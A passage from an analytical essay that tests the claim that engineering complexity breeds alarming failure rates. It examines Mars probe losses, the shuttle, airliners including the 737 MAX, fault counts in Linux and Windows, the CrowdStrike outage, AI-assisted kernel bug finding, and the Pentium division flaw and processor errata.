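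Its best-known forecast came in 2003, shortly before NASA launched the two Mars Exploration Rovers. The Space Review's *Why is Mars so hard?* reports that they scored 0.81 for complexity and had taken 34 months to develop. Successful missions of that complexity had tended to take 80 to 90 months, while those developed as quickly scored 0.5 or less. *Aviation Week* noted that failed missions surrounded the rovers' mission on the schedule chart.

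On the cost chart, however, the mission was in a group that had mostly succeeded. Bearden said that it was very fast but that he thought NASA had funded it adequately. Both rovers landed in January 2004. NASA had designed them to work for about 90 days, but Spirit lasted until 2010 and Opportunity until 2018. Because the rovers shared one design, they count as only one test of the index, and the schedule chart was wrong in that test.

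### Two failures at Mars in 1999

Ray wrote soon after NASA lost two Mars spacecraft within ten weeks. We can use the investigations to examine what part complexity played in each loss.

Mars Climate Orbiter fired small thrusters from time to time on its way to Mars, to slow the spinning wheels that controlled its orientation. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft off course. A program on the ground at Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, calculated the size of each nudge for navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The specification called for newton-seconds, but the program supplied pound-force seconds. Because a pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, the navigators underestimated every nudge by that factor.

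The errors added up over a nine-month journey. The navigators noticed discrepancies and discussed an extra course correction, but the project did not make one. In September 1999 the orbiter passed about 57 kilometres above Mars, when the plan had called for more than 200, and the atmosphere probably destroyed it. NASA's investigators found that nobody had adequately tested the ground software from end to end, and that the navigation team was too small and knew too little about the spacecraft.

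Complexity helped to hide the fault, because one organisation wrote the numbers, another read them, and neither saw the whole calculation. But checking a single thruster firing by hand would have exposed the fault, so missing tests and an overstretched team explain the loss better than a limit on what people can design.

Mars Polar Lander is a better example for Ray's argument. It sent no data during its descent in December 1999, so the investigators could only identify the most probable cause of its loss. The lander's legs were to spring open about 1,500 metres above the ground, and the software was to switch off the engines when sensors in the legs detected the landing. But the jolt of the legs opening could briefly trigger the sensors, and the software could store that false signal. When the software began to act on the sensors at a height of about 40 metres, it would have treated the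 stored signal as a landing and cut the engines.

The lander would have crashed even if its legs, sensors and engines had all worked as their makers intended. Such interactions become harder to foresee as the number of parts grows. In this case, engineers knew that the opening legs could cause false signals, but the programmers' written requirements did not mention them. A test of the legs might have revealed the problem, but the sensors were wired wrongly. The team corrected the wiring but did not repeat the part of the test in which the legs opened.

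Haste and thin budgets probably contributed to both losses, since they make people skip tests, but Bearden's curves alone cannot establish this. According to the data that Smart and colleagues used, both spacecraft were developed in 30 months. For spacecraft of their complexity, Bearden's schedule curve gives about 62 months for the orbiter and 53 for the lander. But each cost about $78 million in 1997 dollars, slightly more than his cost curve gives for the orbiter and a good deal more than it gives for the lander. Mars Pathfinder, which landed successfully in 1997, was nearly as complex as Polar Lander and took only six months longer to develop, but it cost $135 million.

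After the losses, NASA shelved a sister lander to Polar Lander that was still in development. Engineers later took it out of storage, tested it far more thoroughly, corrected the faults they found and renamed it Phoenix. It landed near the Martian north pole in 2008. Conventional design could evidently produce a working lander of that complexity once people had time to look for its faults.

### Probes and landers since then

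Deep-space probes fail fairly often, and often early. In *Statistical Reliability Estimation for Deep Space Satellites*, Grile and Bettinger (2023) found relatively low reliability over 15 years. But in *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Deep Space Satellites and Launch Vehicles*, Grile, Wagenblast and Bettinger (2025) found that the reliability of deep-space craft operated between 1958 and 2022 had risen with time. They do not expect reliability to be a major hindrance to future missions. American missions were the most reliable. If complexity had been overtaking designers' abilities, reliability should have fallen over time.

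Landing is harder than most of what a probe does, because everything has to go right within a few minutes and the lander usually cannot try again. Nine landers or rovers tried to land on Mars between 2003 and 2021, and seven of them worked on the surface. The European craft Beagle 2 and Schiaparelli failed. The successes included the two most elaborate craft, Curiosity and Perseverance, which each weighed about a tonne and descended on cables from a hovering rocket platform.

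Moon landings have failed more often. Thirteen spacecraft tried to land there between 2019 and 2025, counting Russia's Luna 25, which crashed while lowering its orbit. Five landed upright and worked, five crashed, and three toppled or came to rest in the wrong position but sent back some data. The success rate was 38 percent, or 62 percent if those last three count. The successes include China's Chang'e 5 and Chang'e 6, which collected rock, launched it off the Moon and returned it to Earth. Several of the crashed landers only had to land, and three belonged to private organisations that had never landed anything before.

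NASA's science mission failures have also been concentrated among its less expensive missions. Universe Today's *Why NASA’s Cheapest Missions Produce the Least Science* reports that Ari Koeppel and Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, an American space advocacy group, analyzed 90 missions launched between 1994 and 2023. Nine missions that cost less than $100 million failed, as did six that cost between $100 million and $450 million. None of the missions above $450 million failed.

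Bearden found that expensive spacecraft tend to be complex, and so did Smart and colleagues. Within NASA, therefore, the most complex missions seem to have failed least often. That does not mean complexity made them safer, because managers who expect it to cause trouble give a billion-dollar mission years of tests and many outside reviews. For Ray the important point is that these efforts have worked so far, though a taxpayer may care more about how much they cost.

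### Hubble and the shuttle

Ray's list also includes telescopes, and he probably had Hubble in mind. After its launch in 1990, astronomers found that its main mirror had been polished precisely to the wrong shape, because a lens in the instrument used to guide the polishing was about a millimetre out of place. Simpler tests had pointed to an error, but the makers trusted the more sophisticated instrument, and nobody tested the finished optics as a whole on the ground. Unlike Mars Polar Lander, Hubble could be repaired after launch. In 1993 astronauts installed equipment that corrected its view, and it became one of the most productive telescopes in history.

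The space shuttle flew 135 times, and its crew died on two of those flights. Challenger broke up in 1986 after cold weather stiffened a seal in one of its booster rockets and hot gas escaped through it. Columbia broke up in 2003, after Ray's essay, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had seen eroded seals and falling foam on earlier flights, but NASA kept flying the shuttle. The shuttle's complexity may have made it harder to tell which of its many small defects were dangerous, but engineers were capable of understanding both of the fatal ones.

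One loss in about 68 flights is a very high rate for a passenger vehicle. "Alarming" is a reasonable word for it, even if the shuttle's record does not support Ray's explanation.

### Kurzweil's airliners

Airliners are also extremely complex, with millions of parts and a great deal of software. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. At the shuttle's loss rate, the world's airlines would lose about 1,600 aircraft a day. Flying into orbit is much more violent than an airline flight, so the gap does not measure engineers' skill. But airliners have become far safer since the 1970s while carrying more and more software, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that complexity brings alarming failure rates.

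The accident rate does not quite prove Kurzweil's statement that such systems "almost never malfunction". Parts of airliners malfunction all the time, and an airliner may legally take off with certain items not working. The aircraft keeps flying because it has backups and a crew. Kurzweil also said in 2001 that he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam, killing nine people, after a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle to reduce power too early during the approach. The pilots did not notice in time. Investigators could reasonably blame the altimeter, the automation or the crew, so what Kurzweil calls "human error" can be hard to separate from machine failure.

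The Boeing 737 MAX is the strongest case against him. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pointing too steeply upwards. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019 a sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people, and both happened less than two years after the type entered service.

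MCAS did what its designers had specified. The fault was in the design, and the usual process of specifying, reviewing and certifying an aircraft did not catch it. In that sense the MAX supports Ray's doubts about conventional design. But complexity did not make the fault inevitable. The revised software is slightly more complicated because it compares both sensors, and that comparison makes it much safer.

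### What airliners have and probes lack

An airliner manufacturer builds hundreds or thousands of copies of nearly the same design. Satellite builders usually can't, and Hiriart and colleagues point out that this also makes satellites hard to study. An analyst can pool many different satellites and get a precise average that may describe none of them, or study one type and have too few examples to conclude much.

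Airlines also fly each copy many times. In 2024 they made about 111,000 flights a day, more than 800 times as many as the shuttle made in thirty years. If every airliner and every shuttle had a design fault that causes trouble once in 100,000 flights, it would appear about once a day in airliners, but the chance of seeing it at all in the shuttle's 135 flights would be about one in 740. Most probes make a single journey, so their builders may discover a fault only by losing the spacecraft.

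Mechanics can replace an airliner's worn parts between flights, before they fail. After a crash, investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders, and regulators can require every airline to make the same correction. Investigators of the Mars Polar Lander failure had neither wreckage nor a recording to examine. Software engineers often correct distant probes by radio, but they cannot replace a broken sensor on Mars.

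Repetition helps only if people act on what they learn. Iridium had many satellites of one design, so one weakness could disable many of them. After the first MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

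Some evidence suggests that repetition helps in space as well. Bouwmeester and colleagues report that universities which build several satellites improve significantly, even though students come and go. Phoenix also benefited from what engineers had learned from Polar Lander, and it succeeded with much the same design rather than a simpler one.

A new airliner model has far less flight experience than an old one, and test flights can make up only part of the difference. If a design fault causes one crash in 250,000 flights, 2,500 test flights have about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. In airline service, a fleet of 300 aircraft, each flying four times a day, would make 2,500 flights in a little over two days and 250,000 in about seven months.

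## Operating systems: faults, crashes and growth

Operating systems get even more use than airliners, because hundreds of millions of people run copies of the same software for hours a day. An operating system manages a computer's memory, files and devices for all its other programs. Its core, the kernel, has complete control of the machine, so a serious kernel failure usually stops the whole computer. Ray's essay appeared two years after Microsoft released Windows 2000, which was notorious for its bugs even before its release.

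### The 63,000 defects in Windows 2000

A few days before Windows 2000 launched in February 2000, an internal Microsoft memo leaked. It told programmers that customers did not want to buy products with "over 63,000 potential known defects", according to BetaNews' *Microsoft Rushing to Clean Up the Code* (2000). BetaNews' *Microsoft investigates leak of Windows source code* later reported a rumour that Windows 2000 had between 35 and 50 million lines of code, which would mean between one and two potential defects per thousand lines.

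The figure of 63,000 bugs in Windows 2000 combined very different things. *63 000 bugs in Windows 2000* (Maunder, 2000) lists 21,000 postponed items, ranging from real bugs to requests for extra features, and 27,000 comments in which programmers had marked unfinished work or forgotten problems. It also lists 65,000 "potential issues", of which Microsoft thought 28,000 were probably real. These figures don't add up to 63,000, so the categories must overlap or the press must have muddled them. The Register's *Bugs, Gartner and Dell rain on Win2k's parade* (2000) called the headline number "severely misleading" and considered it about normal for a project of that size.

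The memo's count could also have left out most of the faults. Kilgallen, a contributor to a newsgroup for programmers, wrote that some people he knew expected five defects per thousand lines in revised code and ten in new code. At 40 million lines, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 faults. He was inclined to believe a press report that the 63,000 came from a single program that scans source code. Such a program would raise some false alarms and miss many real faults. A newsgroup post is weak evidence, but such scanners existed, and researchers were about to use one to study Linux.

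### How a program counts another program's faults

Static analysis means searching source code for known patterns of error without running it. For example, kernel code often requests a block of memory by calling a function that returns the block's address, or a special value, null, if no memory is left. Code that uses the result without checking for null works until memory runs out. A static checker identifies the functions that can return null, finds every call to them, and reports the calls where the code does not check the result.

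People then have to read the reports, because the checker may flag a result that can never be null. They also need to count how many times programmers could have made the mistake. A program with two memory requests and one missing check has an error rate of 50 percent, while a program with 100 requests and ten missing checks has an error rate of only 10 percent, despite having ten times as many faults.

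In *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), Chou, Yang and colleagues applied twelve such checkers to 21 versions of the open-source Linux kernel, from 1.0 to 2.4.1, and found about a thousand faults. The checkers examine every part of a program equally, whereas user reports overrepresent the parts that people use most. But they find only simple mistakes. They would probably have found no fault in the landing software of Mars Polar Lander, which stored a false signal exactly as it was programmed to.

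### Where the faults were in Linux

Most of the faults were in device drivers, the parts of the kernel that operate particular pieces of hardware, such as a printer or a graphics card. Drivers made up about 70 percent of the code that Chou and colleagues checked, so they should have had most of the faults even at the same error rate as the rest of the kernel. But for some kinds of mistake, their error rates were three to seven times as high. Chou and colleagues suggest that this is because people who write drivers often know the device better than the kernel, and because few people own any given device, so its driver gets less testing.

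They also found that the longest functions (named sections of code that do one job) had error rates two to six times as high as the shortest, which suggests that complexity causes faults. A later study divided the functions of the same kernel version into finer groups by length and found the highest rate among those of 72 to 137 lines. The longest functions had a somewhat lower rate, though still higher than the shortest.

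Chou and colleagues estimated how long faults survive using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which accounts for faults still present in the last version, whose full lifetimes are unknown. The average was 1.8 years. But the researchers had reported several hundred faults to the developers, which probably led to some being fixed sooner. Adjusting for this raised the average to 2.5 years.

### Did growth make Linux worse?

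The later study, *Faults in Linux 2.6* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2014), covered every version from 2.6.0 in 2003 to 3.0 in 2011. The original checkers were not available, so Palix and colleagues rebuilt them as best they could from the published descriptions. They read all 5,169 separate reports that the checkers produced and judged 3,146 to be real faults.

| Versions of Linux | Growth in code | Growth in the faults counted | Effect on fault density |
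|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.4.1 (1994–2001) | more than 17-fold | more than 33-fold | roughly doubled |
| 2.6.0 to 3.0 (2003–2011) | 2.6-fold | 1.125-fold | fell by 57% |

In 2001, the number of faults in the Linux kernel was growing faster than the amount of code, as Ray had feared. This stopped over the next decade because, although programmers introduced faults at an increasing rate, the rate at which they fixed them increased slightly faster. The same checkers found about 0.27 faults per thousand lines in version 2.4.1 and below 0.09 in version 3.0. The fault rate in drivers also fell below the rates in file systems and processor-specific code.

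Palix and colleagues concluded that developers' use of similar checkers had only a small effect on the kinds of fault they studied. A large effect would have made the fault counts misleading, because the checkers would have removed the faults that researchers count and left the rest. Faults still lasted between 2.5 and 3 years on average. Those more likely to have a visible effect lasted as little as one year, as one would expect if people fix what bothers them.

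Nobody seems to have published the same count for the much larger kernels of the 2020s. The newer studies count faults that people or test programs have already found, so they can't give a comparable density. Pebblebed's *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, by Jenny Guanni Qu, covers 125,183 Linux faults since 2005. It uses the notes that developers attach to corrections to identify the change that introduced each fault. The faults lasted 2.1 years on average, and the oldest, in a networking tool, lasted 20.7 years.

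The average of 2.1 years is probably too low. The records Qu used begin in 2005, so a fault fixed in 2007 can appear to have lasted two years at most. When she looked only at fixes made in 2025, almost a fifth of the faults had lasted more than five years. Both samples omit faults that nobody has found yet.

Developers fix regressions, which are faults that break something that used to work, much faster. *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers* (2024) found that half of the Linux regressions it examined were corrected within 12 days. Drivers again had the most faults of this kind. Users notice a regression because they know the previous version worked, whereas a fault present from the start may never annoy anyone enough to report it.

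The Linux kernel has kept growing. In November 2026 Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits* counted 41.6 million lines, of which 31.4 million were code and the rest blank lines and comments. The total depends on the counting program. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the technology blogger sk ran four such programs on a slightly earlier version and got totals between 40.4 and 43.2 million. Most of the difference came from about two million lines of hardware descriptions that one program did not recognise.

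The Linux kernel has grown about thirteenfold since version 2.4.1, counting only lines of C. Ray doubted that human artefacts could grow in complexity by another factor of ten, but Linux is not quite a counterexample because it began far below the tens of millions of lines he had in mind. It has only now reached the rumoured size of Windows 2000, which included much more than a kernel.

Linux's complexity has also grown less than its number of lines. More than half of the code is drivers, according to Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, including enormous generated files that list hardware registers. A computer loads only the drivers for its own devices, so no machine runs close to 40 million lines. A fault in the driver for one company's network card doesn't harm people who own another company's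 card.

### How often do operating systems crash?

How often software fails depends on how often its faults are triggered, as well as on how many it has. Windows 95 and Windows 98 had almost the same fault as the imaginary drip pump. They counted the milliseconds since startup in a number that could not exceed 2³². The count reached that limit after about 49.7 days, and the computer could then stop responding. Microsoft issued a correction in 1999, more than three years after releasing Windows 95. The fault had caused little trouble, presumably because computers then seldom ran for seven weeks without crashing for some other reason or being switched off.

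By 2004, researchers were attributing 85 percent of recently reported Windows XP crashes to drivers. This fits what Chou and colleagues found in Linux, but it is a share of crashes, not a rate. If Microsoft had halved crashes from all other causes, the drivers' share would have risen to 92 percent even though computers were crashing less.

No public data series seems to track the crash rate of Windows, Linux or Android from Ray's time to the present using a consistent definition of a crash. Microsoft has received automatic crash reports since Windows XP but has published only occasional figures from them. Nobody collects reports from all the world's Linux machines, many of which are servers inside companies. Google publishes crash statistics for Android apps, but an app can crash without the operating system crashing.

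Anyone constructing such a series would have to decide what to count. In the 1990s a faulty graphics driver typically crashed the whole computer, whereas on a current version of Windows the screen may just go black for a moment. Most people who used computers in both periods would say that crashes have become much rarer, and they are probably right, but no one can say by what factor.

### How systems contain their faults

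The best reason to believe them is that engineers have added several ways to stop a fault from becoming a crash. The oldest is the separation between the kernel and ordinary programs. The processor gives each program its own area of memory and blocks it from accessing any other memory. If a word processor tries, the kernel ends it and the other programs keep running. Windows 95 and 98 enforced this separation only partly. Windows XP, in 2001, gave home users the stricter design that Microsoft had previously sold mainly to businesses.

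Drivers normally run inside the kernel, so this protection does not cover them. One remedy is to move them out. Minix 3, a small operating system, runs each driver as an ordinary program and restarts it if it fails. Windows has used parts of this idea since 2007. If a graphics card does not respond for two seconds, Windows resets the card and its driver. Running a driver outside the kernel is usually slower, because it has to pass messages back and forth. A kernel without drivers can also be very small, which is part of the reason researchers could prove mathematically that one such kernel, seL4, meets its specification.

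Fuzzing is another way to find faults before users do. A test program sends the kernel automatically generated requests, many of them nonsensical. It keeps the requests that reach code it has not tried before, varies them, and repeats the process until something crashes. Google's syzbot service does this for Linux and reports the crashes to developers. *SoK* (2026) assembled 6,946 Linux faults that syzbot lists as fixed, and 364 more that were still open. All of these faults caused a real crash, at least on a test machine, whereas some of the faults that Chou and colleagues counted may never have caused one.

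A programming language can rule out some kinds of fault. Most kernels are written in C, which lets a program read past the end of a list or use memory after releasing it. Such memory-safety faults can crash the machine, and attackers can often use them to take control of it. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them. Its compiler (which translates the program into instructions for the processor) rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, and adds a check wherever the program might read past the end of a list. Programmers can switch off some of these protections in sections marked as unsafe, which kernels need to control hardware.

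Android provides the best evidence that this works. According to Google, memory-safety faults fell from 76 percent of Android's known vulnerabilities (faults an attacker could exploit) in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024 and less than 20 percent in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the smaller share isn't only the result of other kinds increasing.

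Google achieved this by using Rust and other memory-safe languages for new code, and mostly left the old code alone. The reasoning is that old code has already lost many of its faults, because people have had years to find them. Chou and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in Linux, where the newest files had up to twice the error rate of the oldest. Palix and colleagues later found the highest rate in files between eight months and about two years old, rather than in the newest ones.

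In 2025 Google estimated that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code. Google was assessing its own work, and the Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its faults. But even if Google had missed nine vulnerabilities in the Rust code for each one it counted, the density would still be about a hundredth of that in the C and C++ code. Google also reported that its developers withdrew changes in Rust about a quarter as often as changes in C++. This suggests that the benefit extends beyond memory safety, although the programmers or the tasks may also have differed.

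The Linux kernel had only about 114,000 lines of Rust in mid-2026, well under 1 percent of its code. It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* reports that on the day the kernel's developers published the first vulnerability in that code, they published 159 others in C code. Those counts don't show which language is safer. One vulnerability in 160 is no less than Rust's share of the code, but the comparison is unfair to Rust because it uses the one day on which Rust was certain to have a vulnerability.

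### CrowdStrike, July 2024

All these defences failed on 19 July 2024, when about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The cause was not Windows itself but Falcon, a security program from the American company CrowdStrike. Part of Falcon works inside the kernel, like a driver, so that it can watch for attacks on any program. CrowdStrike also sends it frequent small data files that describe new kinds of attack. The company's own investigation gives the sequence of events:

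1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon that could recognise a new class of attack. The definition of this class listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but the code supplied only 20.
2. The tests did not reveal the mismatch. They, and the first data files sent to customers, accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so Falcon never had to look at it.
3. On 19 July, shortly after 4 a.m. universal time, CrowdStrike sent out a data file that did require a particular value for that item. The program that checked such files beforehand assumed that all 21 items would be there, and approved the file.
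4. Falcon tried to read the twenty-first item in a list of 20 and read some unrelated part of memory. Because it was inside the kernel, Windows crashed.
5. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But many computers crashed again every time they started, before they could receive the correction, so technicians had to go to them one by one and delete the file by hand.

Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The fault was trivial and had been present for five months without causing a failure. Checking whether the list had a twenty-first item would have prevented the crash. As with Mars Climate Orbiter, two parts of a system were built on different assumptions about the data passed between them, and no test had run both together.

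The outage was so large because the computers had the same design fault and received the same file at almost the same time. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working, so organisations that used several operating systems still had some working machines.

Many software companies limit such damage with staged updates. They send a new version to perhaps 1 percent of customers and continue only if it causes no problems. If CrowdStrike had done this with its data file and stopped after the first 1 percent, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Its customers could already delay new versions of the program, but the company sent data files to everyone at once, because new attacks spread quickly and because it did not think a data file could crash a computer. It later introduced staged releases for data files too. Microsoft began working with security companies on a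 way to run their products outside the kernel.

Microsoft estimated that the incident affected less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. One crash on each affected machine would add less than 0.01 to the average number of crashes per computer that year, so someone who looked only at the failure rate might not notice the incident. The annual failure rate is the same whether 8.5 million crashes happen on one morning or are spread over a year, but simultaneous crashes are far more disruptive for an airline that loses all its check-in desks at once.

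The CrowdStrike failure gives Ray's argument only limited support. It shows that a small fault can do enormous harm in a tightly coupled system, so Kurzweil's "almost never malfunction" may be true of each machine and still be little comfort. But nothing about the failure suggests that the software was too complex for its designers. They corrected the fault and the wider weakness with ordinary methods that other companies already used.

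### What language models found in 2026

Until recently, the number of known faults in Linux was limited by how many people and fuzzers were looking for them. In 2026 people also began using language models to find likely mistakes in its source code. Phoronix's *Linux 7.3-rc6 Released* reports that Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and still decides what goes into it, wrote in October of a new "AI normal", with many small corrections to error-handling code.

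Developers submitted 19,671 changes in the opening weeks of work on Linux 7.4, up from 13,963 for 7.1. In Linux Magazine's *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI*, Torvalds attributed the increase mainly to work prompted by AI. He was happier to receive that work early than as corrections just before a release. He added that some developers may have hurried to get their work into 7.4 because they expected it to have long-term support.

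Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the networking code, was less positive. In the period before version 7.3, his team accepted 632 corrections for the current kernel and 648 changes for the next one. According to Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*, he estimated that between a third and a half of those 648 changes were low-priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications that seemed to come from AI. He wrote that the maintainers were "completely overwhelmed", even though they were using several language models to help review the changes.

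Linux evidently still had a great many faults that decades of use, static checkers and years of fuzzing had not removed. Many of the faults the models found seem to be in code that runs only after something else has gone wrong, such as when memory runs out. This code rarely runs, which explains why the faults survived and why they had affected few users. Adams had found the same pattern in his study at IBM.

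The large number of corrections does not show how many faults remain. Many of the changes only tidy the code, and a rise in the number of faults found may mean only that the search has improved. Comparing two independent searches would give a rough estimate. Suppose one finds 200 faults, another finds 150, and 30 are in both lists. The second search has found 15 percent of the faults known from the first. If its 150 faults are also 15 percent of the total, there are about 1,000. In practice both searches would tend to find the easy faults, so the true number would be higher. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for Linux using the new tools.

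At Hatton's rate of one faulty correction in seven, the 632 corrections to the networking code would have introduced about 90 new faults. Linux developers may well do better, but probably not when they are too overwhelmed to read each change carefully.

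## Processors: design errors, checking and silent miscalculation

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but a chip maker cannot remove a faulty circuit from processors it has already sold. Every program relies on the processor, and programmers usually assume it calculates correctly. Intel's Pentium, the only processor on Ray's list, became famous in 1994 for sometimes calculating incorrectly.

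### The Pentium's missing table entries

Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, used a new and faster way to divide, which the hardware historian Ken Shirriff explains in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). In ordinary long division, each digit of the answer has to be right before moving on to the next. The Pentium's method allows negative digits, so a later digit can correct an earlier one that was a little too large. To divide 45,789 by 1,535, one can guess that the first digit is 3, because 15 goes into 45 three times. That is too large, because 3 × 1,535 is 4,605, which is more than 4,578. The next digit is then −1, and 30 − 1 gives the correct whole-number answer of 29.

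Because the guess only has to be close, the processor can look up each digit in a table, using just the leading digits of the two numbers. The Pentium worked in base 4, with digits from −2 to 2, and its table had 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. A division that reached one of them subtracted nothing when it should have subtracted twice the divisor. Later digits could not correct an error that large, because none could exceed 2. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is 1.33382, but the Pentium's answer was 1.33374.

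Intel said that an error in a script had left five entries out of the table. Shirriff examined the transistors under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of which had no effect. He attributes the missing entries to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition.

Intel's testers found the fault in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected the design. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found it again when three Pentium computers gave him the wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could convince an engineer that they needed the accuracy. On 12 December IBM announced that it would stop shipping Pentium computers, and a week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip. The recall cost Intel $475 million.

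Intel and IBM gave very different estimates of how often the fault would affect users. About one in nine billion divisions of random numbers gave a wrong result. Intel assumed that a spreadsheet user makes about 1,000 divisions a day, and estimated one error every 27,000 years. IBM assumed more than four million divisions a day, with an error in about one in 100 million, which gives one error every 24 days. IBM had reason to assume a higher error rate, because real data are not random. Rounding inside a computer often produces values just below a whole number, which were more likely to reach the missing entries. But IBM also sold a competing processor. For a million users, Intel's estimate implies about 37 errors a year, and IBM's about 42,000 a day.

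Kurzweil was right that the fault was subtle and that Intel soon fixed the design, and nobody seems to have traced a serious accident to it. But the fault led to a $475 million recall, so "almost no repercussions" is a poor description. The errors also came without warning, so people who got wrong answers would rarely have noticed.

The fault was in every copy, so it is the kind of failure Ray's argument depends on. But it is weak evidence that the Pentium was too complex for its designers, because a short program that compared each of the table's 2,048 entries with its mathematical limits would have exposed the gaps. The corrected table was also simpler, using 74 rows of circuitry instead of 112.

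### Published errata

The division error was unusually expensive, but design faults are often found in processors that people have already bought. Intel publishes these faults as errata and tells programmers to assume that every processor of the listed version has them, as Yan notes in *Hardware Bugs and Fuzzing* (2024).

In 1997 people discovered that one four-byte instruction could freeze a Pentium until somebody restarted it. Operating-system makers worked around the problem. The computer scientist Sarangi lists several other design errors, including one that temporarily stopped shipments of Pentium III servers in 1999 and another that led to a recall of the Itanium 2. He writes that manufacturers find tens or even hundreds of design errors in almost every modern processor after shipping it.

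Manufacturers can correct some processor design errors by changing the microcode, a layer of instructions inside the processor that controls its circuits. Ormandy's *XSAVES Instruction May Fail to Save XMM Registers* describes a fault in AMD's Zen 2 processors that could discard numbers a program was still using. AMD fixed it with a microcode update in August 2022.

The most systematic collection of errata is *RemembERR*, a database that covers Intel's first twelve Core generations and AMD's processors from 2008 to 2022. It contains 2,563 entries from the companies' documents. Many describe the same fault in different products, so only 1,128 are unique, 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD. Two researchers classified all of them independently, then settled their disagreements over seven rounds of discussion.

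Forty-nine percent of the errata appear only when two or more different kinds of trigger occur together. The most common triggers are changing the processor's settings, switching between power-saving states, and slowing the processor to limit its power use. Over two-thirds of the errata occur in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one, or in a special mode for managing the hardware. A tester who tries one condition at a time in an ordinary program would therefore miss most of them. Intel suggested no workaround for 35.9 percent of its errata, and AMD suggested none for 28.1 percent of its own.

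Some faults survived through eleven generations of Intel processors. This suggests that engineers copied old circuits along with their faults, much as Lanier complained that programmers keep old code. Intel's total averages about 62 new errata per generation, hardly more than the "tens or even hundreds" that Sarangi described for earlier processors. But this count, like fault density, depends on how hard people look for faults.

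### How much of a chip is repetition?

Errata have not multiplied as fast as transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The first Pentium had 3.1 million transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *30-year-old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which data centres were installing in 2025, have 208 billion, about 67,000 times as many. The Cerebras WSE-3, a single chip as large as a dinner plate, has about 4 trillion, 1.3 million times the Pentium's count.

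Ray's remark that most of this growth is repetition fits the WSE-3 almost perfectly. The chip has 900,000 nearly identical cores (units that each carry out instructions), or about 4.4 million transistors per core, not much more than one Pentium has. At the usual six transistors per bit, its 44 gigabytes of memory alone would take about 2.1 trillion transistors, more than half the total. Phone chips are much more varied, but memory cells still occupy nearly 40 percent of their area, according to SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry.

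For designers, the number of distinct parts matters more than the total number of parts. They have to specify, write and check a core only once, whether the chip has one copy or 900,000. Extra copies give random faults more places to occur, but they add no new design faults, except perhaps in the connections between cores.

The number of distinct parts has also grown. A phone chip now combines several kinds of core with separate units for graphics, photographs and neural networks. Nobody seems to publish a count of distinct parts, but the number of errors engineers make while designing a chip is a rough substitute. Course slides from MIT repeat a 2002 estimate that the number of these errors had quadrupled with each generation of Intel processors, reaching about 8,000 in the Pentium 4. Transistor counts grew almost eightfold, from 5.5 million in the Pentium Pro to 42 million in the Pentium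 4.

Ray was therefore right that counting transistors exaggerates the growth in complexity, but the faults suggest that the complexity of designs was still growing exponentially. If so, hardware designers had coped with more complexity than he gave them credit for. The Core 2 Duo, a later Intel processor, had 129 known errata. If the Pentium 4 went on sale with a similar number, checking had removed more than 98 percent of its faults.

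### Checking a design before manufacture

Programmers can run a program as soon as they have written it, but chip designers have to wait months for a factory to make the first chips, and pay for a set of masks, the stencils used to print the circuits. If the chip doesn't work, they must correct the design and pay for another version, called a respin. They therefore do most of their checking on a written description of the circuits, in three main ways.

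The first is simulation. As Austin describes in *Building Buggy Chips*, engineers run the same test on a detailed model of the processor and on a simpler reference model of what its instructions should do. They investigate any difference and keep testing until they think they have covered enough cases. Simulation is slow because a computer has to work out what every circuit does at each tick of the chip's clock.

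Emulation is faster. Engineers load the design into a machine full of reprogrammable chips, which behaves like the finished processor but runs at a fraction of its speed. That is usually fast enough to start an operating system and see whether it works.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a circuit meets its specification for every possible input. It works best on a small unit with an exact specification, such as a divider. Random testing would need about 27 billion divisions for a 95 percent chance of triggering the Pentium's division error at least once, which would take ten months at 1,000 simulated divisions a second. Intel used formal verification much more for arithmetic after 1994. But a proof about the divider does not cover what happens when the processor enters a power-saving state halfway through a division, unless somebody has included that case.

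### Fewer chips work the first time

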